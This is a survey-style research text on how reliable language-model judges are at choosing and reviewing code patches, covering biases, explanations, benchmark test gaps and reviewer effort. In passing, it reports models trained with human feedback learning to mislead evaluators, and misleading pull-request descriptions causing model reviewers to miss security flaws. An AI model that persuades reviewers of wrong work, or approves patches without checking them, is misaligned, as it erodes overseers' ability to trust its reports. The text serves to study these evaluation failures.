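| Written by the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 46.3% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Style preferred by 90% of developers | 65.7% | 46.1% | 69.8% | 84.3% |
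| Long and highly detailed | 51.2% | 61.7% | 69.2% | 81.3% |

Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer about 59% of the time. With a note praising that answer's tone, it did so about 90% of the time. Its accuracy therefore appears to rise sharply when the correct answer comes first and fall sharply when it comes second. Qwen3-4B changed less, and its average accuracy over the two orders stayed within two points of the average without a note, so reporting only that average would have hidden the effect.

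Calling an answer long and detailed made both models less likely to choose it. The length of the code didn't change, so this doesn't show that they are less likely to choose code that is actually long.

In one contest problem, the correct program checked only the 1,000 candidates nearest the median, while the other checked them all and was slow. Without a note, Qwen3-4B judged that the shortcut might miss the best candidate and chose the slow program. When a note said the correct program was produced with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B described the same shortcut as correct and efficient and chose that program. The note happened to help here, but it gave no new reason to trust the shortcut.

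The notes also made verdicts more consistent. Given the same repair pair twice with no note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the same answer 66% of the time. With the note about tone, this rose to 87%, although its average accuracy was only about 53%. So a judge may repeat a verdict because it is following the same irrelevant cue each time. Since verdicts also varied when the same pair was repeated without a note, some of the changes after a swap would have happened without one.

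The evidence from this study covers only very small models. Qwen3-4B also gave a usable verdict on only about 42% of the repair pairs, and the accuracy figures leave out the rest. The paper reports similar effects for a GPT model, but those figures can't count as separate evidence. In every condition, the GPT model's overall accuracy is exactly 8.50 points higher than Qwen3-4B's on repairs, 12.48 points higher on complete programs and 19.03 points higher on test cases. Two models measured separately would not differ by the same amount twelve times, so the data probably contain an error.

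Even so, a selection system has little reason to keep such labels. It can hide the agents' names and any description of a patch as revised or approved.

### Human code, model code and a judge's own code

In the label experiment, telling a judge that its own model family had written an answer made almost no difference. A judge might still prefer code that resembles its own without being told who wrote it.

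Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge functions one at a time, some written by people and some by the same eight models. They conclude that the judges underrate human code and overrate model code. They kept only human functions that passed the tests, so the only mistake a judge could make on these was to reject correct code. On average, the judges rejected 37% of the human-written Java functions, and GPT-4-turbo, the best judge overall, rejected 47%.

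A judge could overrate the model-written functions, because many of them failed the tests, but not the human-written ones, which all passed. Comparing only the functions that passed is fairer. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all the passing Java functions but only 53% of the human-written ones, so it must have accepted more than 72% of the passing model-written ones. Difficulty could explain part of this gap, since the human-written functions covered every problem in the set, while the models had presumably solved mostly the easier ones.

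The same study found little sign that judges favour their own code over other models' code. Only GPT-4-turbo did, and the effect was negligible. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, GPT-5.2 came last of three models even though it judged code quality for all of them.

In this 2026 benchmark, however, the judge determined less than half of each model's score, so the judge's own last place is weak evidence of whether it favoured its own code.

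A judge's general bias toward model-written code does little harm when one agent wrote every patch in the pool, because it favours them all equally. The bias could matter when the pool includes a developer's patch or mixes the judge's own patches with those of other models.

### What swapping the order can fix

A judge that favours whichever patch comes first will reverse its choice when the patches are swapped. Nano's selector counts such a disagreement as a tie, which corrects for position bias but leaves more comparisons undecided.

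Swapping the order of the patches doesn't help with cues inside a patch, such as a confident comment or a docstring. These stay with the same code in both orders, so the judge may choose that patch both times, and its consistent choice will look sound. A system could also compare the patches with their comments removed, but this risks losing some evidence.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) applies the swap to each criterion separately. A model first writes criteria for the task, and a judge compares the two programs on each one. If the judge finds a tie, the system tries to split that criterion into narrower ones. It then repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards any criterion on which the verdict changes. A final model call weighs the results on the remaining criteria.

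The researchers tested this on 3,785 pairs of programs with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. The judge had to predict which program people preferred, or whether they considered the two tied, so the scores don't measure whether the code passes tests. The table shows accuracy as the researchers added each part.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Each program scored separately on each criterion | 55.0% |
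| Programs compared on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Tied criteria split into narrower ones | 62.2% |
| General guidance about human preferences added | 63.6% |
| Criteria that fail the order swap removed | 64.6% |
| Guidance for each type of task added | 66.3% |

The judge favoured the first program on 44% of criteria and the second on 32% before the swap, compared with 40% and 42% afterwards. Removing nearly all of this imbalance raised accuracy by only one point, so a judge can treat both positions equally and still often be wrong.

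Much of the total gain came from the guidance, which another model had drawn from examples of human choices. With this guidance and no separate criteria, the single overall comparison reached 64.4%. Someone choosing patches would need guidance based on test results instead, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

One of the paper's examples shows that a detailed verdict can miss the main fault. The task was to display Rule 30, which turns each cell in a row on or off based on the current states of that cell and its two neighbours. The single comparison chose Solution A for its simplicity. CriterAlign chose Solution B, which is correct, and the paper credits its coloured output, its handling of the edges and its stable layout. But Solution A has the rule wrong in three of the eight possible cases, so it prints a single mark moving diagonally across the screen instead of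 Rule 30's irregular triangle. None of the five criteria listed for this example mentions that mistake, so a developer who read CriterAlign's reasons would not have learned about it.

### From contest problems to repository patches

Some evidence suggests that judges do better on patches than on complete programs. Most of the stronger judges in CodeJudgeBench were more accurate on repairs. In *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 on repairs and 0.93 on newly written code. But the CodeJudgeBench repairs came with a full problem statement and an error message, and the program was short enough to read whole. In real projects, a bug report is often vague, and the relevant code may be in a file the judge never sees.

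In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real patches. They collected 360 issues from Python repositories, each with one patch that passed the tests and one that failed. The judges saw the issue, the patch and up to 40 lines of code on either side of each change, and had no tools. They scored each patch separately by giving the probability that it would fail.

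The table shows how often each judge gave the correct patch the better score on the 200 issues held back for testing, with a tie counting as half. In the last column, GPT-5.5 compared the two patches directly whenever their scores were equal.

| Judge | Exact ties | Separate scores | Separate scores, with ties compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
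| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.5% | 54.8% | 57.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.5's score corresponds to an edge over chance of about 0.24, far above the 0.04 to 0.09 that Qwen3.6-27B achieved on other patches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that lost to PatchFusion, was barely better than guessing, which strengthens the case that PatchFusion beat a weak judge.

Pairwise judging did not show the advantage it had in CodeJudgeBench. When GPT-5.5 compared the two patches directly on every issue, it was right 73.0% of the time, about the same as when it scored them separately. With 200 issues, the margin of error is roughly six points either way. Ties were less common than in CodeJudgeBench, probably because a probability allows much finer distinctions than a score from 1 to 5. Comparing the patches directly only after a tie gave the best result and needed an extra call on 9% of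 issues.

These newer models were still sensitive to wording. Kudum and colleagues asked them for the probability that a patch would fail and a decision to accept or reject it. They used one prompt in which accepting a failing patch was as bad as rejecting a passing one, and another in which it was ten times as bad. The second prompt should lower the probability of failure at which a judge rejects a patch from 50% to about 9%, but it should not change the judge's estimate of that probability.

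Instead, the stated probabilities moved by 14 to 17 points on average. Some of this was random, since repeating an unchanged prompt moved them by 5 to 15 points, but the change in wording had a clear additional effect on three of the four judges. Three judges also became less cautious, lowering their risk estimates on average. Under the high-cost prompt, GPT-5.5's decisions cost 3.74 units per issue, while rejecting both patches every time would have cost 1.

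The researchers instead propose asking for the probability without mentioning costs, then applying the cost rule in ordinary code. This avoided the extra losses, but at the ten-to-one cost ratio the system rejected every patch. Even GPT-5.5, which usually ranked the correct patch higher, could not identify any patch as safe enough to accept.

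## The explain-and-fix experiments: what explanations do to a verdict

Explanations can affect a review at three points. A judge may have to write one along with its verdict, the patch's author may supply one for the judge to read, and a developer may read the judge's explanation when deciding what to do with the patch. In most experiments on these effects, the reviewer accepted or rejected one program at a time, so the results are direct evidence about pointwise judging but only indirect evidence about choosing between patches.

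### Asking for a reason and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models a written requirement and a short Python function and asked whether the function met the requirement. The functions came from three sets of programming exercises (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), with a correct and a buggy version for each exercise. The models couldn't run any code.

One prompt required only a YES or NO. Another required a brief explanation after the YES or NO. The fullest prompt required a YES or NO and, if the answer was NO, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows how often each model rejected the correct programs in HumanEval.

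| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Across all models and exercises, the average false alarm rate rose from 41.9% with a verdict alone to 51.0% with an explanation and 60.7% with an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy programs the models accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. But Mistral rejected fewer correct programs on all three sets when it had to explain its verdict, and more when it also had to supply a fix.

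Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by their main complaint. In nearly half, the complaint was a logic error, often without an example that would prove it. In another 14%, it was based on a requirement that wasn't in the task. For the tag function, an example would be rejecting Patch A because it crashes on `None`, an input that isn't mentioned in the bug report. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

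### How a request for faults can produce faults

These prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. GPT-4o does no hidden reasoning before it answers, so its explanation could not have influenced its YES or NO. The request for an explanation must have changed the verdict.

The fullest prompt may make NO look like the expected answer, because two of its three steps apply only after a NO and the model has little to write after a YES. This can't fully explain the increase, since the middle prompt asked for an explanation of either verdict and accounted for about half of it. A request for a justification may also resemble situations in which people point out mistakes, making the model more likely to continue with criticism.

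Giving a reviewer a list of possible faults can have a similar effect. The small model in the earlier Django example rejected most acceptable patches when it saw such lists, and larger models had the same problem. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* reports that GPT-4.1, given organized but unchecked notes about each patch, rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones. One correct patch to a PHP tool drew a warning for modifying a test file, although it only added tests for the new behaviour. When given the official test results instead of the notes, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 patches correctly.

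Accurate notes can help a reviewer. In 15 artificial cases, the researchers deleted one branch from a correct patch and told the reviewer what was missing. GPT-4.1 rejected all 15 patches with the note and about half without it, while a small Llama model's rejection rate rose from 7% to 100%. Because the note was correct every time, the experiment doesn't show that the models checked it, and their rejections of acceptable patches suggest that they often don't.

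Invented objections harm selection most when the model raises them against some patches but not others, because it can then choose a wrong patch with no invented objection over a correct patch that has one.

### What the replication found

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026), Farrag repeated the experiment with the same prompts and six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag also added Java translations of the HumanEval exercises and checked whether the programs labelled correct really were correct.

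Many of the labels were unreliable. The test code released for MBPP defined its checks but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 exercises, so one faulty reference program could count against a reviewer about six times.

One exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. If a reviewer had noticed this and answered NO, its answer would have been counted as a false alarm.

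Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, leaving 1,036 "audited" programs. Farrag then searched for valid inputs that would cause failures in the programs labeled correct that reviewers had rejected. In all, 79 of the audited programs turned out to be defective. The table compares false alarm rates under the different labels.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Increase |
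|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 points |
| New models, released labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 points |
| New models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 points |
| New models, labels corrected after the search for defects | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 points |

As in the original results, all six new models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix. The rejection rate rose by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.5 under most scoring methods, close to the original increase. The share of buggy programs they accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8% on either set of checked labels.

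Faulty labels explain little of the difference between the two studies. Before the labels were corrected, the false alarm rate for the fullest prompt had already fallen from 60.7% to 20.3% on the same programs with the same scoring. The newer models are the obvious explanation, but the sampling settings and system prompt changed too. Faulty labels explain much more of the remaining 20.3%. Correcting them cut the rate to 5.9%, although that comparison also includes the added Java programs and a change in how Farrag pooled the results.

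The lowest figures may be somewhat too low. After seeing the results, Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected, so defects in programs that every reviewer accepted could have gone unnoticed. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as through an integer overflow, count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

The search also gives a reason to read a reviewer's objections before dismissing them. It found 39 more defective programs among those rejected under the fullest prompt. A reviewer had named the actual defect in 29 of them, so some of the "invented" faults in the original study may have been real.

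The prompt affected stronger models less. On the audited labels, asking for an explanation and fix raised Claude Opus 5.5's false alarm rate by 1.9 points, compared with 7.8 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Two models from the Qwen family showed a similar difference.

### Reasons before the verdict

A reason that comes before the verdict can affect it, unlike GPT-4o's explanations, because the model can still change its answer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested the effect of the order of reason and verdict with Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. It used 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules, checked by simulation, and showed reviewers one module at a time.

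By default, the twelve models gave a verdict and then a short reason. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while eleven of them accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. In some rejections the model misunderstood a rule of Verilog, and in others it invented a requirement about timing or coding conventions. The false alarm rate depends heavily on the task as well as the model. Claude Haiku 5.5, which was also in Farrag's study, rejected only 1.8% of the correct Verilog modules.

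Mahmud then changed whether the prompt asked for the reason before the verdict and whether it required the model to trace the module's logic step by step. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points for three models that usually gave short answers, mainly by reducing false alarms. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

Mahmud also tested each change separately on those three models. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic but still give the verdict first tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

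This is compatible with Jin and Chen's results, because their prompts added explanations after a verdict, while Mahmud's successful prompt moved them before it. DeiBase's judge also wrote explanations before its score, and it did slightly better with them than without. The advice to ask for reasons first applies mainly to models that answer immediately, since results for models that already reasoned at length changed little in Mahmud's test.

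Unlike reasoning before the verdict, majority voting did not improve accuracy. When Mahmud sampled each of three models five times per module and took the majority verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The five votes were identical for 93% to 94% of the modules.

### When the reason and the verdict disagree

Even a sensible reason may not be what led to the verdict. In 15 of the responses in Mahmud's study, a model gave one verdict and then argued for the other. For example, Gemma 4 accepted a module that was supposed to compute XNOR, then wrote that the module computed XOR and was buggy. When the models gave the reason before the verdict, they got all 15 of these cases right.

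Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare each verdict with its explanation and found contradictions in both directions, which a system that uses only the verdict would miss. When GPT-4o was the reviewer, 93% of its 61 contradictions were rejections followed by an explanation that the code was correct. Gemini had 147 contradictions, of which 88% were acceptances followed by a description of a fault.

A similar mismatch occurs with repository patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) also showed reviewers one patch at a time. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had noticed something relevant and named a behaviour of the reference fix.

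Reasons can also conflict with the evidence they cite. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, the small Llama model rejected a correct patch on the grounds that "relevant tests failed", but quoted a line stating that the tests had passed. It rejected that patch in all five of its votes. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), the judge's reasons mentioned compilation errors for five patches, although all five had passed tests that reproduced the bug.

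A contradiction between a verdict and its explanation is visible, but a model could also give a consistent and plausible reason for a verdict it reached because of position or a label. Qwen3-4B may have done this when a note about step-by-step reasoning reversed its judgment of the shortcut in the median problem.

### What the patch's author tells the judge

To measure how an agent's closing message influences a judge, researchers would have to give the judge the same patch with different messages and with no message. There is little evidence of this kind for ordinary, honest messages.

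The notes that Zhao and colleagues attached to programs resemble authors' explanations of their code, but they were only one-line labels. They affected verdicts most when the code was hardest to judge. The table shows how accurately Qwen3-4B chose between two repairs when a note called the first one "refined".

| Repairs | Correct one first: no note | Correct one first: note | Correct one second: no note | Correct one second: note |
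|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| Hard | 43.0% | 61.6% | 54.5% | 36.7% |

The note moved accuracy by about 2 or 3 points in either direction on easy repairs, and by about 18 points on hard ones. If larger judges behave the same way as this very small model, an author's claims would matter most for close decisions between plausible patches.

Other results suggest that an author's account sometimes has little effect. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their judgments. In the R2E-Gym experiments, hiding the agent's thoughts from the trained reader changed its score only slightly.

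Hostile descriptions are more dangerous. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that misleading pull-request descriptions caused model reviewers to miss known security flaws, and that the reviewers caught those flaws when the descriptions were withheld. An honest but mistaken agent doesn't choose its words to deceive a reviewer, so its messages may do less harm. None of these experiments compares a current model's two error rates on the same repository patches with and without the agent's ordinary description.

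### What the judge tells the developer

An explanation gives a developer something to check, unlike a bare verdict. Farrag's results suggest that explanations of real bugs are usually accurate. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, a model that graded their explanations marked 99.5% as identifying the planted defect. The proposed fix passed the exercise's tests 93.1% of the time overall and 85.1% of the time on the exercises with the strongest tests.

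Jin and Chen reported much less accurate explanations. Their reviewers almost always described a bug's symptoms correctly but chose the right type of bug from six categories only 38% to 75% of the time. In one example, a function for counting digits used `while n != 12` instead of comparing `n` with 0. The reviewer identified that condition and explained why the loop stopped early, but described the problem as missing logic instead of a wrong value. This counted as a mismatch, although a developer would probably have found the bug from the explanation.

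Weaker reviewers more often reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. In Mahmud's study, two models judged the explanations, and a person checked every one they marked as false. By this measure, 94% of the correct rejections cited the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

Farrag estimates the results for a developer checking 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. On the corrected labels, each prompt would catch 9.9 of the 10 buggy programs. Asking for explanations and fixes would raise false alarms from 3.3 to 5.3 and provide 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. About a third of the rejected programs would then be correct, and each would come with an explanation of a fault that isn't there. Applying the suggested fix could break a correct program. Of the fixes for programs that still seemed correct after the search for defects, 29%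 failed the tests or didn't run, though this figure comes from only 57 programs.

These studies leave open whether people can tell a sound explanation from a persuasive wrong one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, gives early evidence that they may not. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gives a model higher rewards for answers that people are predicted to approve of. After the models were trained, people working under a time limit accepted wrong programs more often, by about 18 percentage points, and wrong answers to questions on a long text more often, by about 24 points.

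The researchers also trained models by rewarding only correct answers, which for programs meant passing every test. Correctness rose, but human approval increased only slightly or fell. This suggests that the earlier models had learned to persuade because they were rewarded for approval. A judge trained on developers' ratings of its comments could learn to do the same.

The experiment used older models, and the newer studies described here don't repeat it. They test whether explanations are accurate, mostly by having other models assess them. Farrag notes that nobody has yet compared those assessments with human ones or timed developers to see whether the explanations save them work.

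### Withholding the author's account

Removing the agent's message hides the agent's theory of the bug from the judge, but it can also remove useful information. For example, an agent that writes "I did not update the second function" shows the judge where to look. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, the agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 planted omissions.

A system could instead have the judge record a verdict from the issue and patch, then show it the message and ask whether the verdict changes. The judge should give more weight to admissions of missing work than to assurances that the patch works. No experiment here tests this arrangement. Mahmud found that models seldom reverse a verdict they have already written, which suggests making the second decision in a fresh session.

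### Demanding a failing input

An objection is much easier to check if it comes with an input on which the patch fails. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a greatest common divisor function. The model traced the call `gcd(35, 21)` and showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same arguments. Anyone could run that call to check the objection.

Patch A does crash on `None`, but that input alone isn't enough to show a defect, because the bug report gives no reason to think that the patch should accept `None`. Jin and Chen suggest that a reviewer should cite both the exact requirement and a concrete example of a violation. For Patch B, the requirement would be the user's complaint about spaces around tags, and the example would be `"red ,blue"`.

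Someone also has to run the example on the submitted program. Farrag let a coding agent run Python while it reviewed HumanEval programs. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it ran only its own corrected version. Those runs could show whether the correction worked but not whether the original was faulty. The agent rejected 18% of the programs labelled correct in the audited set.

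Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the submitted program and the reviewer's fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o. If the two behave identically, or if only the fix fails, the filter overturns the rejection. On HumanEval, the filter lowered the average false alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's replication, it lowered the rate on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%. The rate at which reviewers accepted buggy programs rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

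The filter worked equally well when Farrag replaced the hidden tests with the examples printed in the exercises. A real reviewer would have those examples, but a bug report may not contain any. A model can write a test instead, but that test may fail because the test is wrong.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* kept only generated tests that failed on the old code, then ran them on the patched code. When a test still failed, the patch was wrong 82% of the time. When it passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time. About 74% of all the patches in that set were wrong, so if the patches with usable tests were typical, neither result was much more informative than the base rate. A failing input therefore needs the same scrutiny as the criticism it supports.

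### Showing rival accounts side by side

A judge that hears only one side has no competing account to test it against. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges were more accurate with debate on every type of task.

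Debate's advantage over giving the judge no arguments was less consistent. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but results on other tasks, including coding, were mixed. A patch judge without access to the repository is like the judge who couldn't see the text, so arguments from two agents that have explored the code might help it. This inference is based on question-answering results, not results about patches.

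Mahmud's study offers some evidence for showing rival programs together, without arguments from their authors. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the modules separately, it got both right in 94% of pairs. When it was shown both together and had to choose the one that met the specification, it chose correctly in both orders for 98% of pairs. Weaker models gained less reliably, and Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of the 114 pairs when the order was swapped. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, since the models were told that one of the two modules was correct.

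## Claude 5.5 reviewers and patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Farrag's reviewers, which included Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, but those programs were short exercises. Agents' mistakes in real repositories can be much harder to spot, especially in patches that pass all the available tests. SWE-bench Verified counts an issue as solved even when the patch is wrong in this way, so a selector gets full credit for choosing it. Researchers need stronger tests than the benchmark's own to measure how often a reviewer catches these patches.

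### What the benchmark's tests miss

SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, not all of the project's existing tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took passing patches from three agents and ran every test file in the repository. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

The researchers then had a model write tests to expose differences between the passing patches and the official fixes, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. They examined 77 of the patches that differed by hand and judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong, since a patch can behave differently from the official fix and still be acceptable. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

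*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also compares patches with the official fix. GPT-4o writes extra tests, and UTBoost runs them on both versions of the code. If the results differ, two of the researchers check whether the original tests missed a mistake.

One such mistake involved the plotting library Seaborn. A function that fits a curve to two columns of data had to handle missing values. The benchmark's test covered only data with values missing from both columns, so one agent's patch passed even though it raised an error when only one column had missing values.

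UTBoost found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 issues. On those issues, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. The researchers also repaired the program that reads the benchmark's test logs, which had misread many test names. With the added tests and the repaired program, they found 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted.

The 15.7% applies only to issues whose tests were already known to be weak, so it doesn't estimate the share of all passing patches that are wrong. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 33 studies and kept the error rates separate because the studies had measured different sets of patches.

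### SWE-ABS: inventing wrong patches to improve the tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. GPT-5 first writes tests for the code that the official fix affects, including lines that no existing test runs. It then writes altered versions of the fix that still pass the original tests. If a wrong version also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. If the new tests reject a correct version, GPT-5 loosens them.

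The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. The top agent fell to fifth place as its resolve rate dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Shen and colleagues later counted the released SWE-ABS results for 39 agents and found that 2,682 of the 14,446 patches that passed the original tests (18.6%) failed the strengthened ones.

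In a sample of 100 rejected patches, SWE-ABS attributes 47 failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. But a strengthened test can also reject a correct patch. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 issues and found that the tests for 53 of them depended on details of the official fix, so they revised these before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding those 53 issues reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15% of the total.

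Even after such corrections, it can be unclear whether a rejected patch is wrong. One Django issue was a request to change how the framework passes a database password to PostgreSQL. The official fix converts the password to a string, and 25 agent patches that don't do this fail when the password is a number. According to the paper's summary, the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. A careful developer might have anticipated them, but a reviewer could reasonably accept a patch that made the requested change.

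### Ninety patches and 810 reviews

Shen and colleagues used the SWE-ABS results to test reviewers on 90 agent-written Django patches that had all passed the benchmark's own tests. The researchers classified 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for 810 reviews in all. The effort setting affects how much a model thinks, writes and uses its tools before answering.

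The reviewer had the whole repository and a command line but no internet access. Its instructions were to reject a patch only if the patch missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. Complaints about style, security, speed or complexity could go in the feedback but weren't grounds for rejection.

Each review covered a single patch, so, as in the explain-and-fix experiments, the results are only indirect evidence about choosing between patches.

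The researchers preregistered only the Opus part of the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before the main reviews began. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory. Zax Shen develops Trust My Bot, an agent system in which a model reviews code before it enters the shared repository, and Hanling Zhang is also a member of the project. Both therefore have an interest in such reviews being valuable, although the results do not favor the model reviewers.

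| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
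| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

In every setting, the reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches but rejected at most 20% of the correct ones. Jin and Chen's reviewers instead rejected many correct programs and accepted few buggy ones. The difference is probably partly because the wrong patches here had already passed one set of tests, and partly because the prompt discouraged rejecting patches for minor faults.

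### What extra effort bought

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. At high effort, Opus rejected 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had rejected at low effort. The differences for Opus and Haiku were statistically significant, while Sonnet's narrowly missed the threshold.

Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. Across the 90 patches, raising effort from low to medium cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch caught. Raising it from medium to high caught only one more, at a cost of $2.30. The researchers had predicted that medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high, but it cost only 20% less.

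Sonnet and Haiku benefited more from high effort. At that setting, Haiku cost about 8% as much per review as Opus at medium effort and missed only two more wrong patches. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good, and Haiku rejected four correct patches while Opus rejected two. Over the whole study, Haiku returned five malformed verdicts, Sonnet ten and Opus none. Malformed verdicts count as rejections in the table.

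At low effort, Opus sometimes hardly checked the patch. It accepted 18 patches without using any thinking tokens, and six of them were wrong. In 23 of its 90 low-effort reviews, it ran no tests from the command line. Accepting a correct patch without checking it still counts as a correct verdict, so the low false alarm rate at this setting makes Opus's reviews look more careful than they were.

Requiring both reviewers to approve would have caught more wrong patches than either one would have, but it would also have added false alarms. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both rejected 22 of the wrong patches. Opus alone rejected another seven, Haiku alone rejected another five, and both accepted the remaining 21. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have accepted only about 13.

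Repeating the same review would probably have helped even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 16%.

### How much a reviewer improves the accepted patches

SWE-ABS's strengthened tests rejected 16.7% of the Django patches that had passed the original tests. At that rate, 167 of every 1,000 incoming patches would be wrong and 833 correct.

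Opus at high effort would accept about 76 of the wrong patches and 785 of the correct ones. Of those 861 patches, 91.2% would be correct, compared with 83.3% without a reviewer. At low effort, 87.5% would be correct, and at medium effort, 90.9%.

The 1,000 reviews would cost about $120. Opus would reject 91 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be mistakes, even though it rejects only 6% of correct patches. Developers would have to recheck the rejected patches or lose some good ones.

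This calculation assumes the patches have already passed tests as good as the benchmark's, which a developer with a new bug may not have. If half the incoming patches were wrong, Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches to only 67.5%.

### Did the reviewers find the actual defect?

Shen and colleagues had Claude models compare the reason given for each rejection of a wrong patch with the behaviour that made the patch wrong, which was usually the behaviour the failing test checked. The reason matched that defect in 146 of the 205 rejections (71%), matched part of it in 23, and was different in the other 36. Some of those different reasons may also have been valid, since a patch can have a defect that the strengthened tests don't check.

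The researchers also examined the 27 rejections of correct patches. The table shows what the main complaint was about.

| Main complaint | Reviews |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the official fix also has | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the issue asked for | 5 |
| A real defect within what the issue asked for | 1 |
| A defect that doesn't exist | 1 |
| Could not be verified | 2 |

Only one complaint was clearly invented. Most of the others described something a developer might want to know but that didn't justify rejecting the patch. In Jin and Chen's study, many false alarms were claims of logic errors that the reviewer never demonstrated. Access to the command line may have helped here. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included an input and its output or a command and its result.

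No person checked these classifications. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did most of the classifying, and Opus settled their disagreements, so they may have missed some of the same problems the reviewers missed.

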